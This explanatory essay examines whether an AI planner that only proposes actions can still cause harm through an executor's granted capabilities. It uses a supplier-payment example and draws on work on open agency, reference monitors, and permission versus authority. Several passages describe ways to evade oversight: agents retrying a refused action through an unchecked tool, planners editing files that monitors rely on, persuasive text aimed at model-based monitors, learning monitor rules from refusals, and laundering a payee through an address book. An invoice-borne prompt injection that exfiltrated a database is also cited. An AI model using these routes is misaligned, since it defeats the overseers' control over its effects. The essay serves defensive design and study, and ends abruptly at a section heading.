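# Can an AI planner that only makes proposals still act through the capabilities its overseer grants?

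## Splitting planning from execution

Separating planning from execution is meant to limit what an AI system can do. Many AI systems now work as agents that read files, run programs, send messages and move money on somebody's behalf. With this separation, the AI system may only propose such actions. A second program holds the passwords and keys and carries out only the proposals that pass a check. Software engineers have long divided programs along similar lines, and several 2026 designs for AI agents do the same. The separation is attractive because it appears to work whatever the AI system is like, since a system that cannot act has no obvious way to do harm. However, the AI system writes the proposals, so it can still affect the world through the ones that are approved.

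The arrangement has four roles. The planner is the AI system that produces proposals, and it holds no credentials. A proposal describes an action and has no effect until another party carries it out. The overseer is the person or body that decides what the system may do, either by approving proposals one at a time or by granting capabilities in advance. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The term does not refer here to an AI system's skill. The executor is the program that holds the credentials and carries out approved proposals. The monitor sits between the planner and the executor and compares each proposal with what the overseer has allowed. It is a reference monitor if it checks every attempted access, cannot be altered by those it checks, and is small enough to verify.

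### One payment from request to effect

A company might use a planner to handle supplier invoices. The executor holds the credential for the company's bank account. The head of accounts, who is the overseer, has granted the executor a capability to pay any of 8 listed suppliers up to 1,000 per payment. The planner holds neither the credential nor the capability, and can only read invoices and order records and write proposals.

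A paper merchant, one of the eight companies on the list, sends an invoice for 740, and a clerk asks the planner to handle it. The planner reads the invoice, looks up the order and writes a proposal with a payee, an amount and an invoice number. No money has moved yet, and none will if the clerk deletes the proposal. The monitor checks only that the payee is on the list and the amount is within the limit, not whether the paper arrived. Both checks pass, so the executor uses the bank credential to send a payment instruction, and the bank transfers 740. If the proposal had named a company not on the list, or an amount over the limit, such as 1,400, the monitor would have refused it and the executor would have done nothing.

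Whether an approval covers the final action depends on when the check happens. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do, treats a proposal as reversible and untrusted, and its execution as irreversible. It places authorisation after the agent's reasoning can no longer influence the proposal and before any contact with outside systems. If the monitor approved a draft payment and the planner filled in the amount afterwards, the monitor would not have approved the payment that was made. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), whose cases include financial operations, traces how a request becomes a goal, then a plan, then a series of calls to software tools, and finally a concrete operation with all its details. An approval from an early stage may no longer be valid when the executor uses its credentials.

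A system can have a separate planner and executor and still lack this protection. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a method for keeping agents from misusing personal data, assigns planning to one AI agent and execution to another. The approved plan and the permitted data guide the executor, but no program enforces those limits, and the paper acknowledges that the executor can deviate from a correct plan. Such a split may well improve results, but it sets no firm limit on effects. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) is stricter, with a policy gate between planner and executor and an independent auditor behind them. Ordinary agents already contain much of the necessary machinery. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as a language model that emits text and a surrounding program that turns the text into actions and enforces permissions. Agents differ in how strict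 that program is.

### The open agency model

The proposal to separate planning from execution in very advanced AI owes much to Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology who later turned to AI. In 2023, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Drexler set out an "open agency model" as an alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent forms goals, plans in private and acts. In an open agency, generative models produce many different plans on request, most of which go unused. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help select one. Various agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while further systems monitor the results and prompt revisions. The open agency model defines these roles without specifying what fills them, so any role, including planning, could in principle go to an arbitrarily capable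 system. Safety therefore does not depend on limiting the planner's capabilities.

In a follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, Drexler assigned the choice among plans to humans and argued for limiting the stakes of any single proposal, so that the whole system can survive serious mistakes by its parts. The cap of 1,000 per payment is a limit of this kind. A more recent restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which was out by January 2026, relies on a comparison with human institutions, in which planning teams generate alternatives, decision-makers choose, and operational units carry out bounded tasks. Such institutions can send spacecraft to the Moon without any one person understanding everything involved.

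One commenter on *the open agency model* roughly estimated how much control people gain by choosing among a planner's proposals. If people could read four billion proposals and pick the best, their choice would convey about 32 bits of information about what they want, because four billion is roughly 2 to the power of 32. A plan for an advanced task runs to kilobytes at least, which is thousands of bits, so nearly all the detail in the chosen plan would come from the planner. The commenter suggested replacing the single selection with repeated feedback, which would let the people in charge convey far more. The estimate is crude, since a few bits can settle the most important features of a plan, but it is a reason to doubt that whoever picks a plan has determined its contents.

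*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a division similar to Drexler's, but bases it on computer security rather than on how organisations work. The precedent is OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, which runs as two processes. An unprivileged process deals with the network, where break-ins are most likely, and a privileged one controls authentication. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process does not gain the powers of the privileged one. Fokou puts an AI agent in the position of the unprivileged process. The agent has no access to files, the network or the command line, and can only send proposals to an engine that validates them and carries out those that pass.

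### A capable planner as the whole problem

A planner capable enough to be useful on hard problems may also have aims of its own, in which case splitting the system only moves the danger into one of its parts. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), in response to Drexler's earlier proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of separate services. Soares argued that either none of the services captures what makes intelligence powerful, and so they are irrelevant, or one of them is so generally intelligent that it contains the whole alignment problem, that of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. He addressed an imaginary Drexler and warned that the portrayal might be unfair.

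The objection entered the debate on open agencies within months, in the discussion of *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 post by the researcher known as davidad. Its design, which davidad has since called largely outdated, separates learning about the world from planning, and planning from acting. Davidad accepted that one part would hold the general intelligence and placed it in the planning step. Formal specifications, and a program that checks plans against them, were meant to keep it on course. Davidad also conceded that the design would bypass the central problem, if that problem is building a system that humanity could happily defer to forever.

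Drexler replied in the same discussion that the objection confuses two separate claims. The argument requires collusion among highly intelligent systems to be fragile, not their intelligence to be limited, and Drexler holds that the conditions for this fragility are quite natural to implement. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a January 2025 essay, gives a longer version of the argument, adapted from a 2019 report. It argues that collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows, as their histories and objectives diverge, and as the channels between them narrow, and harder still if a single defector can ruin it. A deceptive plan would then have to get past a set of critics, any one of which could expose it. Davidad found this convincing for large and carefully designed ensembles, but expected that two very capable systems debating each other without further constraints would almost certainly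 collude.

Soares is right that taking away the planner's credentials does not change its aims. Drexler's reply is compatible with this, because it relies on the relations among the parts for protection. The remaining disagreement is over how far those relations can hold against highly capable systems. They offer little protection in the payments example, where the company has one planner, no critics, and a fixed program as its executor. The program has no goals, so it will not collude with anyone, but it also will not detect a fraud that its rules don't cover. Unless the overseer adds rival planners or critics, all the protection has to come from the monitor and the terms of the grant.

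### Two threats

Soares describes a planner that itself pursues effects nobody authorised. Much of the engineering work on agents instead concerns prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an AI system reads change what it does. Fokou reports a case in which one malicious sentence in a vendor's invoice led a large company's AI assistant to forward the client database to an outside server. In the payments example, an invoice might include a line telling the planner to pay another 900 to settle an old balance. The planner may be honestly trying to do the task it was given and still propose the payment, because an outsider has tampered with its understanding of the task.

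Fokou's monitor judges the proposed action regardless of where the idea came from, so it treats the agent as wholly untrusted under both threats. Outside the monitor, the two threats need different remedies. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a family of "plan-first" designs, in which a privileged planner writes its plan from trusted information alone, before any part of the system reads untrusted text. Later steps may process the untrusted text but must stay within the plan, so a sentence hidden in an invoice cannot add a payment. The drawback is that the plan cannot account for anything found only in the documents, unless the system allows some replanning or restricted feedback.

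This precaution does nothing against a planner with aims of its own, which can produce a bad plan from clean, trusted information. Such a planner also has advantages over a hidden sentence, which somebody wrote in advance, perhaps without knowing the monitor's rules. The planner writes every proposal and, if it keeps a memory of past refusals, can learn from them what the monitor lets through. It can also make sound proposals for months while waiting for a suitable occasion. A defence's success against hidden sentences may therefore be little evidence that it would work against such a planner.

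### The argument and a weaker version of it

Fokou claims that even a fully compromised agent cannot harm the host system, because it can only make proposals and every proposal must pass independent validation. The argument for such a claim, put in terms of capabilities, has four premises.

1. Every effect of the planner passes through the monitor.
2. Nobody can alter the monitor, and it follows its policy.
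3. The monitor permits only what a granted capability covers.
4. What the granted capabilities cover is only what the overseer authorised.

The planner therefore causes no unauthorised effect. In this argument, an effect is authorised only if the overseer meant to allow it, not merely because the grant makes it possible.

Let *E* be the effects the planner causes, *P* the effects the monitor permits, *G* the effects the granted capabilities make possible, and *A* the effects the overseer authorised. The first premise places *E* inside *P*, the third places *P* inside *G*, and the fourth places *G* inside *A*. The second ensures that the monitor in operation is the one the other premises describe. Together they give *E* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *G* ⊆ *A*, where ⊆ means "lies wholly within". The reasoning is valid, so any doubt must be about a premise.

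The first three premises concern machinery, which engineers can test. Fokou did so by leaving out the language model and sending 280 attacks directly to the boundary, as though an attacker already controlled the agent. The default configuration blocked all but three of them (98.9 per cent), and the strictest configuration blocked them all. The separation could guarantee that every attack reached the validator, but not that the validator would recognise it. Fokou also excludes some routes from the scope of the design, such as an agent persuading its user to take a harmful action by hand. No monitor checks what the agent says before it influences the user, so the first premise holds only for effects that the planner brings about through the executor.

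Testing the monitor will not establish the fourth premise, which compares what the overseer granted with what the overseer intended. Suppose the paper merchant sends an invoice for 740 and never delivers the paper, but the planner proposes the payment anyway. The monitor approves it because the payee is on the list and the amount is under the limit. The executor pays, and the company loses the money even though the monitor and executor both worked as designed. The head of accounts meant to allow only payments the company owes, but the capability covers any payment of up to 1,000 to a listed supplier.

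The planner may also influence what the overseer grants. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares two plans for producing the same report. One processes approved records locally, and the other retrieves a broader set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. An overseer who sees only the second plan may assume the task requires that access and grant it. In the payments example, a planner could propose settling all invoices through a payment agency, and a busy head of accounts might add the agency to the list without learning that direct payment would have worked as well. The monitor would then enforce a grant that the planner had shaped.

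Without the fourth premise, the chain ends at *G*, which shows only that the planner's effects stay within what the grants make possible. This weaker conclusion is still useful, because an attacker who controls the planner cannot use the executor to send money to an account off the list or to empty the company's account in a single large transfer. How useful it is depends on the worst thing the grant allows. The head of accounts did not limit the number of payments or make them conditional on receiving goods, so the worst case is a long run of payments of 1,000 to a supplier who has delivered nothing. A company that could absorb that loss can rely on the first three premises alone. Otherwise, it has to narrow the grant or find a reason to believe the fourth premise.

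## What a reference monitor must guarantee

Even the weaker conclusion, that the planner's effects stay within its grants, holds only if no effect can bypass the monitor and nobody can alter it. Computer scientists worked out what this requires in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer but feared that someone with legitimate access would write a program to seize control of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The malicious user in that study resembles an AI planner, because both are already inside the system and can make any request they like.

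Anderson required that programs be unable to bypass the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. One Honeywell computer met none of these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with this check switched off, even when working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

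### No way round the monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, uses the term complete mediation for the rule that a system must check every access to every object. The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Anderson concluded that if a system suspends the check for some program, that program becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standards as the monitor.

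AI agents often break this rule because their general-purpose tools offer several routes to the same effect. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three widely used coding agents and found that the checks sat in individual tools, so an action that one tool refused could be carried out through another. In one product, the model took the unchecked route in all five trials, four times after a refusal. The model need not have been malicious, because a planner trained to finish tasks tries another way when it meets an error, while a conventional program usually stops. The planner therefore tends to find gaps that nobody knew about.

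In the payments example, the company's accounting software might gain a refund function that uses the same bank credential. If nobody extends the monitor to cover refunds, a planner whose proposal to pay 1,400 has failed could propose a refund of 1,400 instead, and the executor would send it.

Moving the monitor closer to the hardware closes many such gaps. *Kairos* (2026), a design for supervising agents, isolates the agent and places the monitor where data enters and leaves the host computer, because a monitor that examines tool calls sees only the actions an agent declares. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, so it can stop one harmful step inside a tool while the rest of the tool's work continues. However, an action's meaning is harder to recover at this level. A payment to the paper merchant may appear as encrypted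 data sent to the bank, and a monitor cannot easily apply a limit of 1,000 to that. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) checks whole actions instead, but requires every route with side effects to lead to one shared gate.

A monitor can save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. *AgentBouncer* stores its decisions for the rest of a run and can extend a single approval to, for example, everything in a folder. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about this kind of reuse, because authority can change after the check. If the head of accounts removes a supplier from the approved list at noon, a monitor that relies on that morning's approval will still allow payments to it.

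### Out of the planner's reach

A planner can tamper with a monitor without touching its code if it can write to the files the monitor relies on. Suppose the list of eight suppliers is in a spreadsheet that the planner updates whenever a supplier changes its address. The planner could add a ninth name, and the monitor would enforce the altered list. The three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested could all overwrite their own settings files in their most permissive mode, although the tests did not establish whether the changes would take effect.

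A planner can also tamper with a monitor that contains a language model by writing text that influences its verdict. Li and colleagues examined two products with such monitors. Both blocked the action whenever the monitoring model failed to give a proper answer, which is the safe way to fail. But both read text the agent had written, and one read the agent's justification for the action. The researchers did not test whether carefully written text could win approval for something harmful.

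Fokou reduces this risk in Parallax by giving the judging model only the proposed action, without the conversation or the task behind it. The judging model must also repeat a secret string in its reply. If the string is missing, the system blocks the action, because text inside the proposal may have taken control of the judging model. However, without the task description, the judging model cannot determine whether an ambiguous action is part of the task. All three attacks that got past Parallax's default configuration were such ambiguous actions.

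The planner may also study the monitor to learn its rules. *Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture* (Xiang, 2026) describes a system that denies the planner access to the audit log and returns only status codes after each action, so that the planner cannot easily work out the rules. This may slow a planner down, but Saltzer and Schroeder advised against any mechanism that depends on attackers' ignorance. A planner that submits thousands of proposals can learn a lot from approvals and refusals alone, so the overseer would do better to assume that the planner knows the rules.

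Tampering can also happen before the monitor is in use. Anderson wanted vetted people to write the security code in a protected environment, to keep a builder from leaving a hidden way in. A company that asks its planner to write or update the monitor gives that opportunity to the system the monitor has to check.

### Small enough to verify

Anderson put little trust in hired attackers as a test of security. If they fail to break in, the system's security is still unknown, since a better team might have succeeded. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson took "small enough" to mean that the mechanism was capable of proof. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the mechanism small for a practical reason. Mistakes that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, so somebody has to inspect the mechanism line by line. They also recommended refusing access unless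 a rule allows it, because mistakes then tend to cause refusals, which users soon notice.

It is hard to keep a monitor small when it oversees an AI planner, because the planner's proposals vary too widely for fixed rules to cover them all. Designers are therefore tempted to let a language model judge the rest. *AgentBouncer* uses a model to judge whether access is necessary and safe whenever a request falls outside a preset profile.

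Parallax has four successive stages: fixed rules, a pattern-matcher working alongside a small trained classifier, a language model, and a human. By Fokou's count, the fixed rules settled 43 of the 280 test attacks, the pattern-matcher and classifier 163, the language model 73, and the human 1. Fokou describes the first two stages, which handled about 74 per cent of the attacks, as deterministic. But the classifier is a neural network, and even if it always gives the same answer to the same input, nobody can establish by reading through it which harmful proposals it will pass. Most of Parallax's protection therefore comes from parts that do not meet Anderson's standard, however well they perform in tests.

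### Telling the planner to ask first

Instructing the planner to seek approval before doing anything dangerous is not a reliable substitute for a monitor. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Qishuai Jing gave this instruction to language models from three families and presented each model with the same 150 cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations. Depending on the model, the five answers to the same case agreed only 49 to 71 per cent of the time, even with the randomness setting at zero.

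The 78.1 per cent figure probably overstates how often the models would have gone ahead without asking. In Jing's headline figures, a request for confirmation counts as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. A model that asked first, as instructed, could therefore be counted as having permitted the operation.

Fokou got the opposite result in preliminary trials with three other models. They refused every harmful request, with or without safety instructions, although a smaller model complied in a brief manual test. Fokou did not find this reassuring, because safety instructions and an attacker's text reach a language model as the same kind of input, and an attack that takes control of the model also disables the instructions. Parallax's separation of reasoning from execution is meant to keep safety from depending on whether the model follows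 its instructions. Before each session, the agent's process tests this separation by attempting several actions that its confinement should prevent, and the system does not start if any of them succeeds.

The two sets of trials used different models and tasks, so their results do not contradict each other. They suggest that whether a model follows such an instruction depends heavily on the model and the setting. A monitor made of fixed rules gives the same verdict on a proposal whichever model wrote it.

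### Measuring the separation

Jing then tested how much a separate monitor helps. In the design, a planner drafts actions, and a policy gate, which is the monitor, allows each one, refuses it or refers it to a human. An executor checks the approval again before acting, and an auditor later reviews a ledger of everything that happened. Jing assumed the planner was hostile or under an attacker's control. The 313 test cases consisted of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to bypass the gate, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file.

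The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded among the 117 attempts to get round the gate that could have worked at all.

| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Direct execution, with no gate | 98.3% |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% |
| Full architecture with four roles | 30.8% |
| Full architecture plus operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox limits what a running program can touch, however the command that started it was worded. Adding one stopped 27 attacks that the full architecture had let through, leaving nine. Jing warns against crediting the four roles with this improvement, since the sandbox belongs to the operating system. Because the gate checks a description of the action while the sandbox restricts the action itself, they fail in different ways and work well together.

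Saltzer and Schroeder use the term separation of privilege for a protection that requires two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box. Once different parties hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. The protection is lost if one deception can obtain both keys. This could happen if two copies of the same language model each had to approve a planner's proposals, because they would probably be deceived by many of the same arguments.

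The added safety made the system less useful, because it refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1 per cent. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its permitted area was narrower. The initial count was 20.4 per cent, but Jing reviewed each refusal and found that five came from an error in the simulation of the sandbox. The auditor also lost between 10 and 31 per cent of the records when several programs wrote to the ledger at once, until Jing added a lock that made them take turns.

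The study is limited because one independent researcher carried it out on one Windows machine, and the 7.7 per cent comes partly from a simulation of how the sandbox behaves. As a check, Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, and five of the 66 that could be evaluated (7.6 per cent) took effect. However, none of the five was among those the simulation had predicted would succeed, so the close match in the totals is little evidence that the simulation is right. The language-model baseline used a smaller sample of cases, so it can be compared only roughly with the four-role system.

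Fokou's tests of Parallax show a sharper conflict between safety and usefulness. The default configuration missed three attacks but blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest configuration caught every attack but also blocked 18 of the legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of those refusals because it was trained on prompt-injection text, not on agents' actions. A company would soon try to disable a monitor that held up a third of its genuine invoices.

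Both authors also improved their systems in response to testing. Jing finalized the test cases before evaluating any version, but the tests exposed defects, and the main results come from the system's fourth version. Fokou found that the first set of rules left several kinds of sensitive file unprotected, and added new rules and 17 patterns before obtaining the reported results. This is a sensible way to build a monitor, but the final scores partly reflect attacks the authors had already seen, whereas a capable planner would look for new ones.

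### An approval for one exact action, used once

Jing's tests found four defects that design reviews had missed, and two of them led to new rules for approvals. The first version of the system tied an approval to a description of the action, so the file to be run could change after the gate had approved it. Under the new rule, the gate computes a digest of the file, a short code that in practice changes if any byte changes, and the executor computes it again just before running the file. This raised the block rate for attacks on approvals from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent.

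An early version also blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse an approval. The figure rose to 100 per cent when Jing made each approval valid for a single use and had the executor itself record it as used.

In the payments example, the first rule keeps anyone from raising the amount after approval. Without the second rule, the executor could pay the paper merchant's invoice for 740 twice, with each payment under the limit.

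If an approval can be used only once, the monitor needs a rule for actions that fail halfway. In *Agenra*, a policy language for agents (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), the monitor marks the approval as used before the tool runs, so a failed attempt still counts. If the connection to the bank drops just after the executor sends an instruction, nobody knows whether the money has moved. Marking the approval as used first may delay a payment, but the executor cannot use the same approval to pay twice. Xiang also makes approvals expire after 30 to 300 seconds and ties each one to the state of the system at the time, so that a planner cannot save it for a better moment.

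An exact copy of an instruction can have a different effect later. For example, "Pay supplier 5" will send money to a different account if somebody changes the account number recorded for supplier 5. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* therefore ties authorisation to the effect the action will have under a trusted record of the system's state, and to the version of the software that will carry it out.

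Another of Jing's defects was a programming error that made two kinds of request fail every time. Because the system treated errors as refusals, it seemed to be enforcing a strict policy. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice mistaken refusals quickly, but that is less likely when the requester is a program, which may not report the refusal to anyone.

### What verification covers

A proof can establish more than any number of tests because it covers requests that nobody thought to try. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of their monitor in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program, and proved that the core has certain properties. The proofs don't cover the software that translates policies and passes requests to the core, or the tools that carry out the actions, all of which must also work correctly. They also assume that every relevant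 action passes through the monitor. Xiang's formal guarantees similarly assume that no path bypasses authorisation. Engineers therefore have to establish complete mediation separately for each system they build.

The proof also does not cover the policy. Anderson described certification as two steps, first proving that a model of the system is secure and then showing that the real system matches the model. Both steps take the list of authorised actions as given, and an outside authority must decide what belongs on it. An overseer may be unable to write a complete list, because whether an effect is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can fully specify in advance. *Kairos* therefore treats any monitor that can only allow or block as bound to err, either by refusing legitimate work or by letting attacks through.

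Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues show how easily a policy can miss its purpose. In their example, an agent must send the public part of a private report to a colleague named Alice, once. A policy that lets only public information go to Alice's address still lets the agent send her unrelated public text. Another rule can require the text to come from the program that removes the private fields, but an attacker's document can also pass through that program and use up the one permitted release. Closing this gap takes a further rule about where the program's input came from. The monitor enforces each version of the policy correctly, but someone who knows the task's purpose has to notice what the policy is missing.

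## The difference between permission and authority

The fourth premise is that the granted capabilities cover only what the overseer authorised. It can fail even when each grant is sensible, because other programs respond to what the executor does. To test it, an overseer has to distinguish what a party may do itself from what it can cause to happen. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro called the first permission and the second authority. Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), develops the distinction.

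Permission is a right of direct access that the protection system records. Authority is everything a party can bring about, directly or through others that respond to it. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file. Bob does not, but he has permission to send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has the authority to write to the file, although the protection system does not record it and nobody has broken a rule. His authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions, so he would lose it if she started refusing his requests, even if no permission changed.

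A planner that can only make proposals is an extreme case of Bob. It has no permission to change anything itself, but its authority includes whatever the executor will do in response and whatever follows from that. In the original payments example, withholding the credentials removed almost all of the planner's permissions but left it with authority over every payment the executor's capability allows.

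Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to give each program the least privilege it needs. Miller and Shapiro point out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, which are very different. An overseer who considers only permissions might think a planner without credentials is already safe.

### An address book and a nightly copy

Suppose the head of accounts grants the executor a second capability, to edit the company's address book, so that the planner can propose a correction when a supplier moves. Each night, another program copies the address book into the supplier list. None of the permissions allows anyone to pay a stranger.

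The planner can still use two proposals to get money to a company that has never supplied anything. On Monday it proposes an address-book entry for the company, including a bank account number. The monitor approves the entry because the grant covers edits to the address book, and the executor saves it. That night the copying program adds the company to the supplier list. On Tuesday the planner proposes paying the company 900. The company is now on the list and the amount is within the limit, so the monitor approves the payment and the bank transfers the money.

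The planner's influence passes from its proposal to the executor, then through the address book, the copying program and the supplier list to the payment. The table compares each program's permissions with its authority.

| Program | Permission | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Read invoices and order records; submit proposals | Edit the address book; add companies to the supplier list; have up to 1,000 at a time paid to any of them |
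| Executor | Edit the address book; pay listed suppliers up to 1,000 at a time | Add companies to the supplier list and pay them |
| Copying program | Read the address book; write to the supplier list | Determine which companies the executor can pay |

A search for tampering could easily miss this path, because neither the planner nor the executor has permission to write to the supplier list and the copying program works as intended. The set *G* of effects that the granted capabilities make possible has to include the payment to the stranger, even though such a payment appears in neither grant.

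Permission and authority also differ in real products. In *AuthorityLens*, Shaojin Chen, Huihao Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials. For 13 configurations of three coding agents, they then determined which outcomes were possible and who had to take part in each. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a Plan mode in which the main agent may not use the ordinary file-editing tool. Plan mode can still bring about the same 537 outcomes as the unrestricted Build mode, because the agent can use the command line and delegate work to helper agents that can use it too. Gemini CLI, another product, has a Plan mode that removes the command line as well and can bring about only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the product's other modes.

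Chen and colleagues also found a setting that hardly changes what a system can do but greatly changes who has to agree. Codex, the third agent, can produce 597 of the 599 outcomes when it has to ask for approval, but 279 of those need the agreement of a second party, either the user or a reviewing model. With full access, it can produce all 599 alone. An overseer therefore needs to know both which effects are possible and whether anyone else has a chance to refuse them. In the address-book case, nobody has that chance, because fixed rules approve both proposals.

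### Predicting what a grant will allow

Before approving a grant, an overseer would like to know everything the planner could eventually bring about with it. Miller thinks this generally cannot be calculated, because it depends on how every program along the way will behave. Checking the current permissions is easy but gives false reassurance, as the address book shows. Miller instead proposes calculating a larger set of effects that is certain to include everything the planner could actually cause. If paying a stranger is outside that set, the planner cannot cause such a payment.

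There are two ways to calculate such a set. Let *EA* be the planner's eventual authority. The set *TA* comes from the arrangement of permissions alone, assuming that every program might do anything its permissions allow. The set *BA* also uses what is known about how some of the programs behave. Then *EA* ⊆ *BA* ⊆ *TA*, so both sets are safe to rely on, but *TA* is often too large to be useful. For example, the bank accepts any payment instruction that carries the company's credential. If the executor might do anything its permissions allow, a planner that can send it messages might be able to empty the account, and the overseer would have to reject even the original arrangement.

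*BA* gives a more useful answer because it accounts for the monitor's refusal of payees who are not on the list. It excludes paying a stranger in the original example, but includes it once the company adds the address-book grant and the nightly copy. If the copying program only updated the details of companies already on the list, the permissions would not change, but *BA* would again exclude the payment.

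The calculation is only as reliable as the overseer's knowledge of the programs it depends on, which is another reason to keep the monitor small enough to verify. The overseer does not need to know how the planner will behave. Miller and Shapiro argue that simple programs can limit what arbitrarily complex and untrusted ones bring about, and that security theorists overlooked this because they assumed every program was hostile. Miller's definitions were informal, but *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal versions of them and of the bounds.

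### Why there is no general test

Even predicting permissions can be impossible. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether someone could ever gain a given right. They represented a system as a table with a row for each active party, a column for each thing it might access, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands add or delete rights, rows or columns, but only if certain rights are already present. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

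A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell of the access table that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues recommended removing trusted parties from the table before looking for leaks. Otherwise, the system looks unsafe just because an owner could give a right away, even if that owner never would.

They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system, because such a table can simulate any computer. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simplified computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and replacing one symbol at a time according to its current state. Each cell of the tape is represented by a party in the table, and each party owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A party's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's state. Each move becomes a command that checks for the matching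 rights and replaces them with new ones. If the machine moves past the last cell it has used, the command also creates a new party. The right that represents the machine's final state therefore leaks only if the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine whether every machine will do so, which means no algorithm can determine for every system whether a right can leak.

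The question becomes answerable if the commands cannot create anything new, but the calculation is probably far too slow for large systems. It is also answerable if each command makes only one change. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected a mistake in the original analysis of how hard this case is. The case is too restricted to be of much use, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

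The undecidability result rules out a single method for deciding, in every system, whether a right will leak. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take it to mean that nobody can ever decide this, though by 2003 researchers had shown that the question was decidable for at least three particular systems. An overseer should therefore keep the rules for changing permissions simple. If the planner could have the executor install new programs and pass capabilities to them under complicated conditions, there might be no way to work out where those capabilities would end up.

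The payments example has no such rules. If the table records only a right to pay "listed suppliers", no right moves, so nothing leaks, yet the stranger still gets paid. A table with a separate column for each payee would show the executor gaining a right to pay the stranger, but only if whoever drew up the table knew about the nightly copy and included it as a command.

### A model with a quick answer

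The take-grant model allows fewer kinds of change, which makes a fast test possible. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) presented the test in the same year as the proof that no general test exists. Permissions in the model are arrows between parties and objects, and only four rules can change them. A party with the "take" right over something may acquire any right that thing holds. A party with the "grant" right over something may give that thing any right the party holds. A party may also create new things and give up rights.

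These rules are simple, but their combined effects are easy to misjudge. Suppose the executor may take rights from a backup program, and the company assumes that rights can flow only towards the executor. The backup program can create an empty folder over which it has both special rights. The executor takes the "grant" right over the folder from the backup program and uses it to give the folder its payment right, which the backup program then takes from the folder. Bishop (1988) explains in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that two cooperating parties can pass rights in either direction, whichever way the arrow between them points.

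The test only has to look for certain kinds of path between a party and someone who holds the right, so it runs in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if parties can create any number of new objects. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) extends the analysis to theft, in which a party obtains a right that no original owner granted to anyone. Somebody can still trick an owner into handing over a different right that makes the theft possible. The paper also shows how to calculate the smallest number of parties that must act for a right to spread. An overseer could use this number to work out how much help a planner needs.

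Bishop's version of the model also covers information, which can spread without any transfer of rights. If one program writes to a file and another reads it, information can pass from the first to the second. In the payments example, the executor reads proposals and writes to the address book, and the copying program reads the address book and writes to the supplier list. Bishop's rules therefore show a path from the planner's proposals to the supplier list, and the search for such paths is just as fast. The rules do not show what the copying program does with the information, so the overseer still has to examine the program to find out whether it would add a new company. Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between permission and authority from earlier work by Bishop and Snyder on transfers of rights and information.

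An overseer can use a search of this kind before approving each new grant. The head of accounts would then have several ways to break the path:

- refuse the executor permission to edit the address book;
- limit its edits to phone numbers and postal addresses;
- stop the copying program from adding companies;
- have a person confirm every new supplier.

Either of the last two would also protect the list from anyone else who can edit the address book. But the search covers only the programs in the graph, so it will miss the path if the head of accounts doesn't know about the nightly copy.

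### Internet access at the AI Security Institute

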